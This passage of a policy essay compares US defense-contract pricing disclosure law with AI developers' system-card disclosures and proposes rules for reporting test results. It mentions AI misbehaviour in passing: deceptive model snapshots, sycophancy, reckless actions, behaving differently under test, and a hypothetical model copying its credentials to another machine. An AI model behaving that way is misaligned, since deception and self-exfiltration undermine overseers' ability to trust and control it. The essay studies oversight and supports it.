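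The Army replied that the sheets had proved very accurate. The labor figure changed by only 0.0001 hours per flare between August and September. The Board answered that estimates naturally improve as a job nears its end, and that it was "impossible to point to a time along the continuum" when they become good enough to certify. The September report met that standard, but only on Friday, and the Army didn't claim that Alloy had deliberately delayed it.

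The other ground was reliance, the requirement that the missing data influenced the price. During the negotiation, the Army's engineers had objected that the older jobs no longer reflected how efficient Alloy had become. The Army used the average of those jobs anyway, and in return Alloy dropped a 10 percent allowance for the inefficiency of new plants and new workers. The automated order came from the old plant, so the Army could have learned nothing about that inefficiency from its figures. None of the Army's witnesses could say specifically how the figures would have changed the price. The contracting officer testified to signing on the assumption that the Army could recover any overcharge later.

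The reliance finding seems sound, but the finding that the sheets were not data is harder to accept. The Board thought that prudent negotiators would expect the savings on the automated order to affect later prices significantly. The sheets were therefore plainly relevant, and Alloy could withhold them only because the numbers weren't final. TINA also covers the facts behind a judgment. Alloy could presumably count the total hours worked on the production line and the flares already finished, even if it couldn't yet say how many hours each flare had taken. The Board acknowledged that Alloy had some of the relevant data in time, but excused it from disclosing the hours worked because the number of flares used to calculate the hours per flare was an estimate.

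A practical argument for the ruling is that people who sign a certificate have to know what it covers when they sign it. D'Andrea also testified that unreconciled sheets had often turned out to be wrong. But the company controls the procedure that turns an estimate into a fact. Covington suggests that Alloy may have won this point because it had followed its normal practice, which the Board seemed unwilling to second-guess.

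### Sorting AI safety information

A developer about to release a model holds much the same mix of information. The table applies the pricing law's distinction to the main kinds.

| Information | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raw test scores | Fact | Anyone with the files can recount them, at least if a program did the grading |
| Failed runs | Fact | The log shows what happened, although deciding that a run is invalid is a judgment |
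| Transcripts | Fact | They record what the model wrote and did |
| Partly graded results | Mixed | The grades so far are facts, and the expected final score is an estimate |
| Staff warnings | Mixed | What someone saw is a fact, and what they conclude from it is a judgment |
| Risk ratings | Judgment | A rating is an opinion about what the test results mean |
| Forecasts | Judgment | Nobody can check a prediction on the day someone makes it |

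Failed runs are probably the easiest category to abuse. Suppose a developer runs a hacking test ten times, discards three runs because of software faults and reports the average of the other seven. That may be proper, but if the model did best in the three discarded runs, a reader would want to know. Under TINA's definition, the developer wouldn't have to defend its decision to discard them, because that is a judgment, but it would have to disclose the runs and the model's scores in them.

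Scores also become less factual when grading takes expert judgment. A program can check whether a model broke into a test server, but an expert's rating of how useful the model's advice would be to someone making a toxin is an opinion. It still makes sense to treat the rating as a fact about the test, much as the regulators treated the existence of a judgment as factual. The developer would then certify that the expert rated the advice seven out of ten, without certifying that the rating was right.

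The items that Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose about internally used models include both facts and judgments. A score on a public benchmark and the share of the company's internal computing that goes to those models are facts. How the models "broadly" differ in ability from public ones is largely a judgment. They also mention Anthropic's figure that its Mythos Preview model raised staff productivity by an average factor of four. If that average came from timed work, it would be a fact. If staff estimated their own gains, it would be an exact calculation from inexact inputs, like one of Alloy's cost sheets.

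A risk rating in a system card could not be defective under this scheme. If a developer has three alarming test results, discloses them all and still rates the risk as low, it has complied, just as a contractor can disclose 100 hours and propose 120. A completeness certificate would let outsiders see the evidence and disagree with the rating, but it would not improve the developer's judgment.

TINA's treatment of management decisions would carry over well to AI safety disclosures. If an executive with the authority to do so cancels a planned test or relaxes a safeguard before release, that decision is a fact in the sense of *Lockheed*. A junior researcher's warning is harder to fit in, because the pricing cases would probably treat it, like the personnel department's memo, as an idea from someone who lacked the authority to decide. That makes sense for labor costs, which an idea doesn't affect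 unless someone adopts it, but a danger can exist whether or not management accepts the warning.

### What the Alloy ruling would excuse

Most preliminary test results would not have to be disclosed if a court applied the *Alloy* reasoning. Suppose a developer stops collecting data from a dangerous-capability test on Sunday, releases the model on Monday and finishes checking the results on Friday. Staff check for broken tasks, wrong answer keys, runs that ended too early and cases in which the model cheated. Until they finish, they can truthfully say that the score might change, so the score would lack the certainty that the Board required.

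A court could distinguish *Alloy* and require a developer to disclose the finished grades from an incomplete test. If staff have graded 300 of 500 answers, the 300 is an actual count, so the score so far doesn't depend on anything like equivalent units. This argument would be stronger for exam-style tests than for tests in which experts spend weeks trying to get dangerous help out of a model and form an overall view at the end.

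The problem would be worse for AI than for flares. Alloy controlled when it reconciled its books, but the Army had a say in when to agree on a price. An AI developer controls both when it finishes checking a test and when it releases the model. It could keep a bad result out of the system card by releasing the model before the checks were complete, without lying or even departing from its usual practice.

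Companies respond to this kind of line. After *Lockheed*, Goddard advised contractors to clearly label plans that were not final as "Preliminary" or "Draft", and to stop anyone from acting on them before management approved. This was ordinary legal advice, and the controls may well have improved record-keeping. But under the same rule, labeling an evaluation report "draft" would give an AI company a reason not to disclose it.

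### Disclosing unfinished results with a label

An alternative is to require developers to disclose unfinished results and label them as such. On the label, developers would state how much of the work was done, who or what did the grading, which checks remained and when they expected to complete them. They would also have to state how staff chose the answers graded so far, because a reader can learn much more from 300 answers picked at random than from the 300 easiest to grade.

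The pricing rules already contain most of what certifying provisional results would need. Officials can obtain uncertified judgments alongside certified facts, and *Texas Instruments* allows a report to be accurate about what it represents. A developer could therefore certify that it held a provisional score on the as-of date and that the label was correct, without promising that the score would hold up. The certificate would still be true if later checks changed the score, but not if the developer had withheld it.

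If this rule had applied in 2006, Alloy would have given the Army its August cost sheet with a note explaining how it had estimated equivalent units. The Army had already estimated how much labor automated production would take, and it could have checked its estimates against Alloy's figures. Given its uncertainty about the new plants, it might have agreed to the same price anyway, but its negotiators would have had both sets of figures when they decided.

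The rule has drawbacks. Provisional results are often wrong, and an alarming one could spread widely before the developer corrected it. A developer could also hide one bad result among hundreds of harmless ones. The regulators behind the 2010 rule warned that demanding more data than necessary makes proposals more expensive and purchases slower, and the same would be true of model releases. The best remedy is probably to limit the duty to results that would matter if they held up. An unfinished test in which the model is performing poorly on every dangerous task could wait for the final report.

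Some results would also be unsafe to publish, whether or not they are finished. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving summaries to the public and details to regulators or trusted outsiders, and that would work here too. It would also make false alarms less harmful, because the first people to read a provisional number would know how to interpret it.

The rule would not stop a developer from postponing a test until after release so that it had no results to disclose. But if staff had planned the test and a manager postponed it, the developer would have to disclose that decision.

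### A draft definition

TINA's definition can't simply be copied with "safety" in place of "price", because a system card has no buyer or seller, and its many kinds of reader would disagree about what matters. A prudent evaluator, someone who tests models professionally, is a better standard. There is also no price against which to measure significance. The nearest substitute is whether a fact could change a conclusion about the model or the safeguards it needs. A definition along these lines might read:

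> A safety-relevant fact is any fact the developer holds on the as-of date that a prudent evaluator would reasonably expect to significantly change an assessment of what the model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Test results count even if the developer hasn't finished checking them or has discarded the run. An unfinished result is significant if it would be significant once confirmed, and the developer must state what work remains. The term excludes risk ratings, forecasts and other judgments, but includes the facts behind them. It also includes decisions to change, postpone or drop a test or safeguard, and written warnings from staff.

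A hypothetical developer is testing whether its model gives useful help with biological weapons. The night before release, an automated grader has graded a random 300 of the 500 answers and classed 38 percent of them as dangerous. The developer's own limit is 30 percent. In past tests, experts overturned about a third of the grader's "dangerous" marks, so the developer honestly expects a final figure of around 25 percent.

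Under *Alloy*, the developer could stay silent. Under the draft definition, it must disclose the 38 percent, because a confirmed result above the limit would clearly be significant and its expectation that the figure will fall is only a forecast. It must also disclose the grader's past error rate, a fact that an evaluator would need to interpret the score. With both figures, a reader could work out the likely result. Without this requirement, the developer alone would decide which alarming results are probably mistakes, though it may think it unfair to have to publish a number it doesn't believe.

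The definition works less well for a message in a team chat. A researcher writes that the model seems to behave differently when it suspects a test, and that the release feels rushed. If transcripts show the model discussing whether it is being tested, the developer may have to disclose them regardless of the message. But the researcher may have only an impression, formed over weeks of working with the model. TINA would then exclude the message as pure judgment, while the draft includes it because it is a written warning.

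That wording is too broad. A company with thousands of employees would have to search every chat for signs of unease, and employees would write fewer messages if they expected outsiders to read them. Counting only formal reports would make the search easy, but managers could then discourage staff from filing any. It would be better to define warnings by their content. The last words of the definition should cover only "written warnings in which staff describe something they observed or ask the developer to change or delay the release". The researcher's remark about the model's behavior would then count, and the developer could disclose it without naming the researcher. The remark that the release feels rushed would not count on its own, but a request to postpone the release would.

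## The as-of date and what happens to late information

A certificate of completeness can cover only what the company held by a certain moment, even though a researcher's warning the morning after a release can matter as much as one from the night before. New information keeps arriving, so without a cutoff date, any later discovery would make an honest certificate false.

The signatory of a TINA certificate identifies the proposal, the as-of date on which the data were accurate, complete and current, and the date of signing. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, liability depends on the state of the data on the as-of date. A cheaper quote that reaches the contractor a week after that date doesn't make the certificate false, and TINA imposes no general duty to pass it on.

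The as-of date causes trouble because nobody at a large company has all of its information. A purchasing office may hold a quote that the negotiators have never seen. Accountants close the books once a month, so nobody knows June's overheads in the middle of June. Days or weeks can also pass between the agreement on price and the signature, and more information comes in during that time.

### Cut-off dates and "reasonably available" data

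The two sides can choose an as-of date earlier than the price agreement, but it must be as close to the agreement as practicable. They can also set separate cut-off dates for different kinds of data, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation encourages them to do this in advance to avoid spending weeks exchanging updates. A cut-off can coincide with the contractor's regular reports. For a price agreed on June 20, the contractor might provide supplier quotes up to that day, labor records up to June 15 and overhead costs up to May 31.

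If a contracting officer learns before the parties agree on a price that the contractor's data are wrong, the officer must tell the contractor immediately, even if the correction would raise the price.

When officials calculate a price reduction, they must consider when the missing data became "reasonably available" to the contractor. This protects a company whose overhead figures didn't exist yet, but gives little protection to one that failed to look for existing data. The regulation treats data anywhere in the company's or a subcontractor's organization as reasonably available if they concern matters significant to both the company's management and the government. Significance depends on the purchase, which leaves much room for dispute.

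A large enough change to a contract needs its own certificate. Officials measure the change by adding the size of the increases to the size of the decreases, so the two can't cancel out. A change that removes $1.5 million of work and adds $1 million counts as a $2.5 million change, even though the price falls by only $500,000.

These rules have so far survived a rewrite of the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation. *FAR Overhaul* keeps the three blanks, the cut-off dates and the test of reasonable availability. The defense department switched to the new text on pricing in March, and the White House budget office (OMB 2026) announced the first of three sets of proposed rules in June.

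### Aerojet's unopened bids

Some information reaches a company before the as-of date without anyone reading it. In 1989 Aerojet was the government's only supplier of nitroplasticizer, an ingredient in explosives and propellants. That July the Army ordered about 395,000 pounds of it, with the price to be negotiated later. On June 20, 1990, the two sides agreed on a price of about $18.5 million and Aerojet signed its certificate. The price assumed that nitroethane, the main raw material, would cost $1.98 a pound.

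By then Aerojet had asked two suppliers for new bids on nitroethane. The bids had arrived, but June 20 was also the bidding deadline, and the company kept bids sealed until the deadline had passed to prevent fraud. The government had encouraged this caution. According to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals (ASBCA), the Air Force cited Aerojet in 1987 for failing to keep faxed bids confidential. Aerojet's staff opened the envelopes on June 21 and found that the lower bid was $1.45 a pound.

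Government auditors reported the omission sixteen months later, and Aerojet had to refund $483,813 plus interest. It sued to get the money back, arguing among other things that the quotes had not been reasonably available. It lost before the Board, and on appeal the Federal Circuit ruled against it two to one in *Aerojet Solid Propulsion Company v. Thomas E. White* (2002).

The majority held that the existence of the bids and the date Aerojet would open them were cost or pricing data. It didn't say that Aerojet should have opened the bids early. Chemical prices were swinging sharply at the time. A negotiator who expected the new bids to be low could hurry to close the deal before anyone opened them, and one who expected them to be high could stall until afterwards and ask for more.

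Judge Bryson, dissenting, called this speculation. The Board had seen no evidence that Aerojet manipulated the timing, and nobody at the company knew what the bids were. The government's witnesses had testified that they would have used lower prices to bargain, but not that hearing about sealed bids would have changed what they did. They already knew that Aerojet would be asking for quotes around then. Bryson asked how the case would differ if Aerojet had waited until the day after the agreement to request bids. The majority replied that a contractor that chose to wait until the talks were over to seek updated prices would be contradicting its own certificate.

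Bryson seems right on the facts. The size of the refund is especially odd, since it reflected the full gap between $1.98 and $1.45, while Aerojet had withheld only the existence of two bids. The court never had to address this, because Aerojet did not dispute that the government had relied on its data. But the majority's rule is still a good one, because any as-of date tempts people to schedule events around it, and Aerojet could have told the Army in one sentence that it had new bids and would open them on June 21.

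The Woodrow ruling was much more favorable to the contractor, Alloy Surfaces, which had finished the relevant order weeks before its price agreement. If both decisions are good law, a company may sometimes withhold an unfinished figure but may have to disclose that one is coming.

### How a sweep works

Contractors try to avoid such surprises with a sweep. Suppose a radar manufacturer agrees on a price on a Tuesday. Its pricing staff write to every office and major subcontractor that contributed to the proposal and ask for any relevant data they held by the end of that day. The purchasing office finds two newer quotes, and a factory sends a labor report that nobody had forwarded. The staff compare these with what the government already has, estimate the effect on the price and send the new material over. The government's negotiators then study it, and the two sides may adjust the price. Someone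 at the company signs the certificate only after these steps are finished.

Sheppard Mullin's *OSD Issues Policy Guidance Rejecting "Sweeps" Data* (2018) describes sweeps as a practice that industry and government had both embraced for decades. The law firm argued that some lag is unavoidable, and that the sweep gave the government all the data while protecting the contractor from liability.

The defense department has viewed sweeps less favorably. Williams (2018), in *"TINA" Sweep Policy Change*, a talk at the university that trains the department's buyers, traced sweeps to the 1980s and listed the bad habits they had encouraged. When officials asked for current figures during negotiations, a contractor could answer that it would supply them in the sweep. The officials then agreed on a price without all the facts and had to negotiate again when the rest arrived.

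Contractors also had a reason to let the sweep drag on. TINA lets a company offset overstated costs with understated ones if it can prove that the understated data were available before the as-of date. A contractor that learned during the talks that a subcontractor's price had fallen sharply could therefore withhold this and spend the sweep looking for understated costs to offset it. It might then hand over large volumes of unsorted records, perhaps after the government's pricing specialists had moved on to other work.

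Williams gave no figures for how often this happened, and was explaining a new policy on behalf of the department that had adopted it. Sheppard Mullin advises contractors. Their accounts are compatible, because a sweep can be an honest search at one company and a stalling tactic at another. The two look much the same from the outside.

No published figure appears to isolate the delay that sweeps cause. GAO found in 2018 that 129 weapons-related contracts took from less than a month to more than four years to go from solicitation to award. Officials told GAO that one factor was how quickly contractors answered requests for more information, a category that is related to sweeps but much broader. According to later GAO figures, the median time for defense contracts of $50 million or more rose from 185 days in 2019 to 255 days in 2022, while the median for contracts between $250,000 and $50 million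 fell from 36 days to 29. If the department's 2018 crackdown on sweeps sped up large purchases, other factors more than offset the gain.

### The defense department's crackdown

The crackdown began with a June 7, 2018 memo from Shay Assad, then the department's director of pricing. According to Dentons' *DP/DPAP Guidance Increases Defective Pricing Risk For Contractors Certifying Current Cost/Pricing Data* (2018), the memo told officials to request the certificate no later than five business days after the price agreement. Officials were to award the contract before examining any data the contractor sent after the agreement, and then decide whether it showed that the certified data had been defective.

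Sheppard Mullin called this absurd, arguing that officials would refuse to look at data that a contractor was offering in order to comply with TINA, and then bring a claim against the contractor under TINA. It also warned that a whistleblower might accuse a company of recklessness for signing while its sweep was still under way.

The department's standing guidance, DFARS PGI's *PGI 215.406-2 Certificate of current cost or pricing data*, is less strict than the memo and asks for the certificate "preferably within 5 days". It lets officials either set late data aside until after the award, as in the memo, or treat the price agreement as void, negotiate again with the new data and get a new certificate. Officials should refer persistently late contractors to the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), which can consider the lateness when it reviews how those companies prepare their estimates.

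Officials may not accept a certificate that the contractor has reworded to cover data it submitted after the price agreement. Such wording would let the contractor claim to have disclosed everything, while the government kept paying a price its negotiators had agreed to without seeing all the data.

DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026) renumbered this guidance as PGI 215.403-4 and changed very little else.

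Sheppard Mullin's objection to setting late data aside has some merit, because doing so replaces a quick correction with a slow claim, which took until 2002 in the Aerojet case. But the guidance also lets an official who thinks the late data matter reopen the talks, which answers most of the objection. It also rightly puts pressure on contractors in the weeks before they agree on a price. The firm's own advice to contractors included postponing that agreement until the sweep was finished, which is roughly what the department wanted.

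### Which version of the model?

A contractor certifies data about a proposal that stays fixed once the two sides agree on it. An AI developer, by contrast, saves many copies of a model during training, called checkpoints or snapshots, and its staff and outside evaluators often have to start testing before the final copy exists.

Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet discloses that the company ran its tests for catastrophic risk on six snapshots, from an early one with little fine-tuning to the released model. The snapshots had different strengths, so Anthropic used the highest score that any of them achieved on each test. This is a sensible way to avoid underrating what a model can do, but it is less useful for assessing how the model behaves, because the last weeks of training can introduce a problem that no earlier snapshot had.

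They can also remove one. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and found that it deceived people so often that Apollo advised against deploying it. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card in May 2025 and explained that it had since addressed a training problem in the snapshot. A less candid company could have argued that the result was irrelevant because Apollo had tested a different model. The same question came up in 2026 with Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, which described reckless actions by earlier versions of the model during internal use.

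The draft definition of a safety-relevant fact in the previous section would cover these results, because a prudent evaluator would want to know about them. But a score alone could make the released model look safer or more dangerous than it is. The certificate should therefore name the exact version being released, and the developer should state which version produced each result and what it changed afterwards. The first blank on the TINA certificate, which identifies the proposal, is a modest precedent.

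Models also change after release. On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published an addendum to its GPT-5 system card about conversations with users in distress. It compared the August 15 version of ChatGPT's default model with an update released on October 3. OpenAI deserves credit for naming both versions, but people had been using the new one for 24 days before they could read the results. A certificate signed at GPT-5's launch in August would not have covered anything OpenAI learned about the October version.

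Under TINA's rule for contract changes, work removed and work added both count. A similar rule could be used to decide when an update needs a new certificate. If an update makes a model better at refusing to help with weapons but worse at noticing that a user is suicidal, the developer should count both changes and shouldn't be able to say that overall safety is unchanged.

Other problems appear only when many people use a model. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas so readily that the company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI wrote that its automated tests and trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off. A certificate dated April 25 might have led OpenAI to disclose the testers' remarks, but it could not have covered the many complaints that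 followed, which were much stronger evidence.

### Three ways to set the date

An AI certificate could use a single date at release, separate cut-offs followed by a sweep, or a release date with a duty to correct the record later. The table shows how each design would treat four kinds of late information.

| Late information | Single date at release | Cut-offs and a final sweep | Release date plus duty to correct |
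|---|---|---|---|
| On release day, a bad result is sitting in another team's files | The certificate covers it, but the signatory may not know about it | The sweep should find it | The certificate covers it, and the developer must publish it once someone finds it |
| A test finishes six days after release | Readers learn at most that the test is under way | Readers learn at most that the test is under way | The developer must publish the result if it is significant |
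| The developer updates the model three weeks later | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the duty extends to updates |
| Users discover a dangerous failure two months later | Not covered | Not covered | The developer must publish it once it has confirmed the failure |

A single date requires the least work and is the easiest design to understand. It is also the easiest to game, since the developer chooses the release date and can release on Monday if it fears the result of a test that ends on Friday. The rule from *Aerojet* would help by requiring the developer to list every safety test under way on the as-of date, with the day it expected the results. Readers would then know which results to ask for and when. The list would take an hour or two to write and would be worth having under any of the designs.

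Cut-off dates would let a developer finish its card without checking every new log file. The card might cover automated test results up to two days before release, expert studies up to a week before, and serious incidents up to the last evening. Most of these gaps between cut-off and release could be much shorter than in procurement, because test logs are usually on the company's own servers and nobody has to wait for monthly accounts to close. In procurement, the government has to agree to an earlier cut-off. A developer would be setting its own, so a law or a regulator would have to set the longest gap allowed.

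A developer could still get around the cut-offs by scheduling an awkward test for the day after a cut-off, or by sweeping only the teams it expected to have good news. The list of tests under way would expose the first tactic. A narrow sweep is harder to detect from outside, but the rules could at least require the developer to record which teams it asked and what each answered.

The sweep should come before the release. Procurement sweeps come after the parties agree on a price, largely because neither side wants to lose the deal, and Sheppard Mullin warned that customers wouldn't like to wait. An AI developer doesn't need anyone's consent to wait two more days, though the delay could do considerable commercial harm in a close race with a rival. But if the developer sweeps afterwards and finds something alarming, the public already has the model. For the same reason, the option of setting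 late data aside should not carry over to AI. The government can recover an overpayment with interest years later, but nobody can undo a week of public access to a dangerous model, and a developer can't recall model files that people have already downloaded.

Even a perfect sweep finds only what the company already holds, so the cases in the last two rows of the table require a duty to correct. TINA has no such duty, but operators of US nuclear plants have a comparable duty to report significant new information. The developer would keep the original card online and add a dated correction within, say, ten working days of learning something that would have belonged in the card if known at release. That would be too slow for a substantial update, so the developer should sign a new certificate before the new version goes live.

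This design takes the most work, because someone has to keep reading incident reports and test results for as long as the company offers the model, and decide each time whether the new information is significant. Companies would probably publish too many trivial corrections at first, to be safe, and readers might stop paying attention to them.

It would also revive the old excuse about sweeps. A developer in a hurry could leave a result out of the card and tell itself that readers would get it in the correction. So a correction shouldn't cure a certificate that was defective on its as-of date. But if developers that report an omission fare no better than those that don't, they have an incentive to keep quiet. The rule would therefore have to distinguish what the developer held on the as-of date from what it learned later. The developer would owe no penalty for later discoveries that it published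 on time, and a reduced penalty for old omissions that it reported promptly and voluntarily.

A duty to correct might also discourage developers from testing their models after release, since a company that stops looking has nothing to report. The list of tests under way gives some protection, because developers would have to disclose dropping a listed test, but it doesn't cover tests that nobody had planned. For those, the public would depend on outside researchers and users, who can test a released model and tell the developer what they find. The ten days begin once the developer has that information.

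## Who signs, and whose knowledge counts

A company's knowledge is spread across its people and files, and whoever signs for it will have seen only a small part. The TINA certificate allows for this by having signatories vouch for the data "to the best of my knowledge and belief", so someone who searched properly but missed a supplier's quote has not lied. The government can still cut the contract price, and section 3706 of the U.S. Code lets it do so even if nobody signed a certificate.

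The certificate and the price cut rest on different promises, so they don't contradict each other. The certificate is one person's statement of what they believe. The price cut comes from a contract clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.215-10 Price Reduction for Defective Certified Cost or Pricing Data* (2011), in which the company accepts a lower price if defective data raised the original one. The price cut doesn't depend on what anyone knew. Knowledge matters mainly for an extra penalty, which applies only if the company knowingly submitted defective data. The company also gives up certain arguments in advance, including that it never submitted a certificate.

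If a vice president signs after a careful search and auditors later find a cheaper quote in a factory drawer, the company still owes a refund even though the vice president told the truth.

This is less harsh than it sounds, because the refund is not a punishment. In *Singer Co. v. United States* (1978), a federal court upheld a $227,755 price cut against a Navy contractor that had not deliberately withheld anything. The court reasoned that the company would never have received the money with proper disclosure, so repayment only put it "back into the position it should have been in".

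That reasoning doesn't fully apply to AI, because an overlooked test result leaves no overpayment to return. The nearest equivalent of a refund would be for the developer to publish the missing fact and redo any conclusion that depended on it, at its own expense and regardless of who was to blame. A fine for an honest oversight would need some other justification.

### Who should sign

The certificate has blanks for a name and title, but the Federal Acquisition Regulation sets no minimum rank for the signer. In the Singer case, a vice president who ran the business as general manager signed it. At Alloy Surfaces, the signer was the chief financial officer, who also negotiated the price and gave management its monthly cost reports.

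Certifying "to the best of my knowledge" gives a company an incentive to choose a signatory who knows very little. A head of communications, for example, could honestly sign almost any certificate. This matters less under TINA because the company owes the refund whatever the signatory knew. An AI certificate would have a weaker no-fault remedy, so the choice of signatory would matter more, and the rules should specify the role. The best candidate is the executive who can order every team to search its files and can hold back the release. A head of safety research might understand the results better, but if they can't delay a launch, they would be answering for someone else's decision.

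### Whose knowledge becomes the company's

In the Alloy case, the Army argued that the finance chief's position made his knowledge the company's. It relied on earlier rulings, including one about Arral Industries, which Woodrow cites for the rule that data are reasonably available if people at management level are aware of them. The rule goes back to a case about Aerojet-General, where senior managers knew of analyses showing that a subcontractor's quotation was excessive. The Board held that their awareness was enough to make the analyses reasonably available. Alloy still won its case, because the Board thought the company's figures were too uncertain to certify.

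A manager's knowledge of the data is enough to count against a company, but the company can't defend itself by showing that its managers didn't know. In *Aerojet Solid Propulsion Company* (2000), the Board ruling that preceded the appeal over the unopened bids, Tunks describes a case involving the manufacturer Sylvania. One branch of Sylvania held data that would ordinarily have taken 30 to 37 days to reach the company's negotiators. The court held that the data were reasonably available because a "simple telephone call" would have solved the problem. When Aerojet argued that its own negotiators didn't know the bids had arrived, the Federal Circuit called this irrelevant.

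A company can't avoid its duty to disclose by writing an internal rule, either. Grumman had a policy against disclosing draft documents, but the Board held that it should have disclosed a draft cost analysis anyway. Aerojet's rule against opening bids early fared better because it existed to prevent fraud and the government had approved it.

Most of the excuses that have worked are about time, and Hartman lists several in *McDonnell Aircraft Company* (2003). One contractor had only a weekend in a war zone to update its list of materials. Another faced an urgent purchase of combat radios with about 650 parts from 200 vendors.

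The law is less clear when only a junior employee knows. Staff mistakenly stamped one of Aerojet's sealed bids "Late Bid," and a parts buyer covering for a colleague on vacation then briefly handled it. The government argued that he had seen the price. The Board found that he hadn't, so it didn't need to decide whether his knowledge would have bound the company.

Most of this would suit an AI developer. If the training team sees that the last week of training made a model more deceptive, and nobody tells the people writing the system card, the company would still count as knowing, because one message to the training team would have revealed it. Developers have good reasons to restrict some results, such as detailed findings about biological weapons. *Aerojet* suggests a sensible approach to these, in which the restriction can excuse the people writing the card from seeing the contents, but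 the company must still disclose that the results exist and arrange for someone with clearance to review them.

A workable rule for junior staff is to count what they know only if it is in the company's files or a team leader also knows it. An observation that a researcher never wrote down or mentioned to a team leader would fall outside the certificate. Some real warnings would be missed, but a company can't search people's memories.

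### Suppliers, testers and cloud hosts

McDonnell Aircraft had to answer for a document it had requested but never received. In 1988 it was negotiating with the Navy over infrared pods for F/A-18 jets. It expected to buy the pods from Ford Aerospace, which expected to buy the lasers inside them from Ferranti, a Scottish firm. On April 28 a Ford analyst finished a 13-page review of Ferranti's latest offer. The review's first page was stamped "PRELIMINARY". According to the Navy, the review indicated that the lasers would take fewer hours of work than Ford's proposal assumed.

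Ford didn't pass it on. Five days later, government auditors reported that Ford had not completed its cost analysis. McDonnell asked Ford for data several times but didn't get the review. In June McDonnell and the Navy agreed on a price of $165.6 million, and in August a McDonnell official signed the certificate.

The Navy later demanded $4.5 million. McDonnell protested that this was "strict liability" for data it didn't know existed and had no legal right to demand, since Ford was not yet under contract. Hartman replied that the price-reduction clause covers known and unknown data alike, and that a contractor accepts the risk by signing a contract with that clause. The contractor can put a similar clause in its subcontracts and recover the money from the supplier. The Navy received $1,214,500 plus interest, the amount both sides had agreed on if McDonnell lost. McDonnell had also given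 up its other defenses, including the argument that the review wasn't cost or pricing data, so the ruling decides only whether the review was reasonably available.

The result seems fair between McDonnell and the Navy, because McDonnell chose Ford and could bargain with it and sue it, while the Navy could do none of this. But the evidence can be hard to get. The Federal Acquisition Regulation recognises that the information needed to prove a subcontractor's data defective may be available only from the government, which must protect trade secrets when releasing it.

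An AI developer also depends on other companies. Some supply graders who score a model's answers, and cloud companies may run the model for their own customers and see how people misuse it. McDonnell's rule fits the grading companies well, because the developer chose them, needs their work, and can require them to hand over everything by the as-of date. The rule is harder to apply to cloud companies, whose contracts with customers may prevent them from sharing what they see. They could report directly to a regulator, and the developer's certificate could name those that had reported and those that had refused. Companies that run an open model without a contract with the developer should not count as suppliers.

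Outside safety testers need more lenient treatment than a contractor's suppliers, because a developer can usually release a model without outside testers, while a contractor can't build a jet without suppliers. If the developer were liable for everything METR or Apollo Research had noticed and not yet reported, it would have a good reason to invite fewer testers. Passing that liability to the testers by contract, as Hartman suggested for suppliers, would be worse, because a small nonprofit that feared a claim from OpenAI would probably stop testing. The developer should instead have to ask each tester in writing for its findings, including preliminary ones, and disclose the answers. If a tester still withholds something, the developer's certificate should remain valid.

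### Results that no person has read

AI agents now run tests and write up the results, so a developer can easily accumulate more reports than its staff will ever open. Suppose agents run 40,000 trials over a weekend, and one of their summaries contains a note that the model copied its own access credentials to another machine, but nobody reads that summary before the release on Monday.

*Aerojet* is the closest pricing case, since the company held sealed envelopes and had to disclose only that they existed. But Aerojet had a government-approved reason for leaving them shut, while an AI developer usually leaves summaries unread only because there are too many to read. The cases about urgent purchases are of little help to the developer, because it picks its own release date. The Sylvania branch office is a better comparison, because the company had the information and a quick inquiry would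 have found it.

The inquiry has also become much easier. An old sweep took weeks of letters between offices, but a developer can now have a model search every test log in an evening. The certificate should therefore cover any significant result that such a search would reasonably have found, whether or not a person had read it. If the developer can't search a batch in time, it should say how many trials the batch contains and when someone will review them. It should also disclose which model did the search, because a developer that uses the new model to look for evidence against that same model is relying on what it is supposed to be checking.

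### Delivering a fact or burying it

The Singer case concerned disclosing a fact, which is a different problem from possessing it. The company attached a sheet of labor figures dated October 1967 to its proposal for a Navy weapons system. It produced a new sheet most months, and the figures were falling because the work was taking fewer hours. By the time the company certified its data in May 1968, the October sheet was badly out of date.

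Singer argued that the government already had the newer sheets, and in a sense it did. One auditor at the plant received them in a routine distribution, and two other officials there saw them attached to some of the 30 to 40 proposals Singer submitted every month. The auditor had noticed the downward trend but didn't know that Singer failed to update its proposals, while a price analyst knew that Singer didn't update them but hadn't noticed the trend. The negotiator, in Washington, didn't know about the trend or the failure to update.

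The court held that a contractor must physically deliver the information and make its significance to the negotiation known. Singer could have done this by telling any one of the four officials that the new figures applied to this proposal. It had no right to expect busy people to work that out from papers they had received for other purposes. Under a related rule in the U.S. Code, a contractor can't argue that the contracting officer should have noticed the defect. But according to Woodrow, it can satisfy its duty by showing that the officials actually knew the data.

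Singer also argued that it should repay only $23,417, because the last regular sheet before the certificate dated from March. The court rejected this too, because newer weekly and monthly figures existed and a Singer manager had testified that he could produce an updated sheet almost at once if pressed. The court thought the government shouldn't have to wait for a regularly published report. This seems inconsistent with the leniency Alloy later received for its unreconciled cost sheets, although Singer had only a calculation left to do, while Alloy also had to make estimates.

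A developer could bury a fact in much the same way. One appendix of a system card might report that a model gives dangerous chemistry advice when its filter is off, while a separate document for business customers explains that they can turn the filter off. Both facts are public, but a reader who has only one doesn't see the danger. Under the Singer rule, the developer would have to put them together.

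The front of the card could list each significant fact, where to find the details and which of the card's conclusions it bears on. The developer wouldn't have to say how much weight each fact deserves, since that is a judgment. Giving a result to one regulator or evaluator shouldn't count as disclosure to everyone, except when the material is too dangerous to publish. The actual-knowledge defense should mostly disappear, because a card has thousands of readers and the developer can't show what they all knew.

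### Choosing not to test

These rules make it riskier for a developer to have unfavorable test results, and the easiest way to avoid having them is not to run the tests. A developer that runs 200 tests for dangerous abilities has 200 results it might fail to disclose, while one that runs five has fewer to find and can sign the same certificate. The most serious objection to completeness certificates is therefore that, on their own, they could reward the less careful company.

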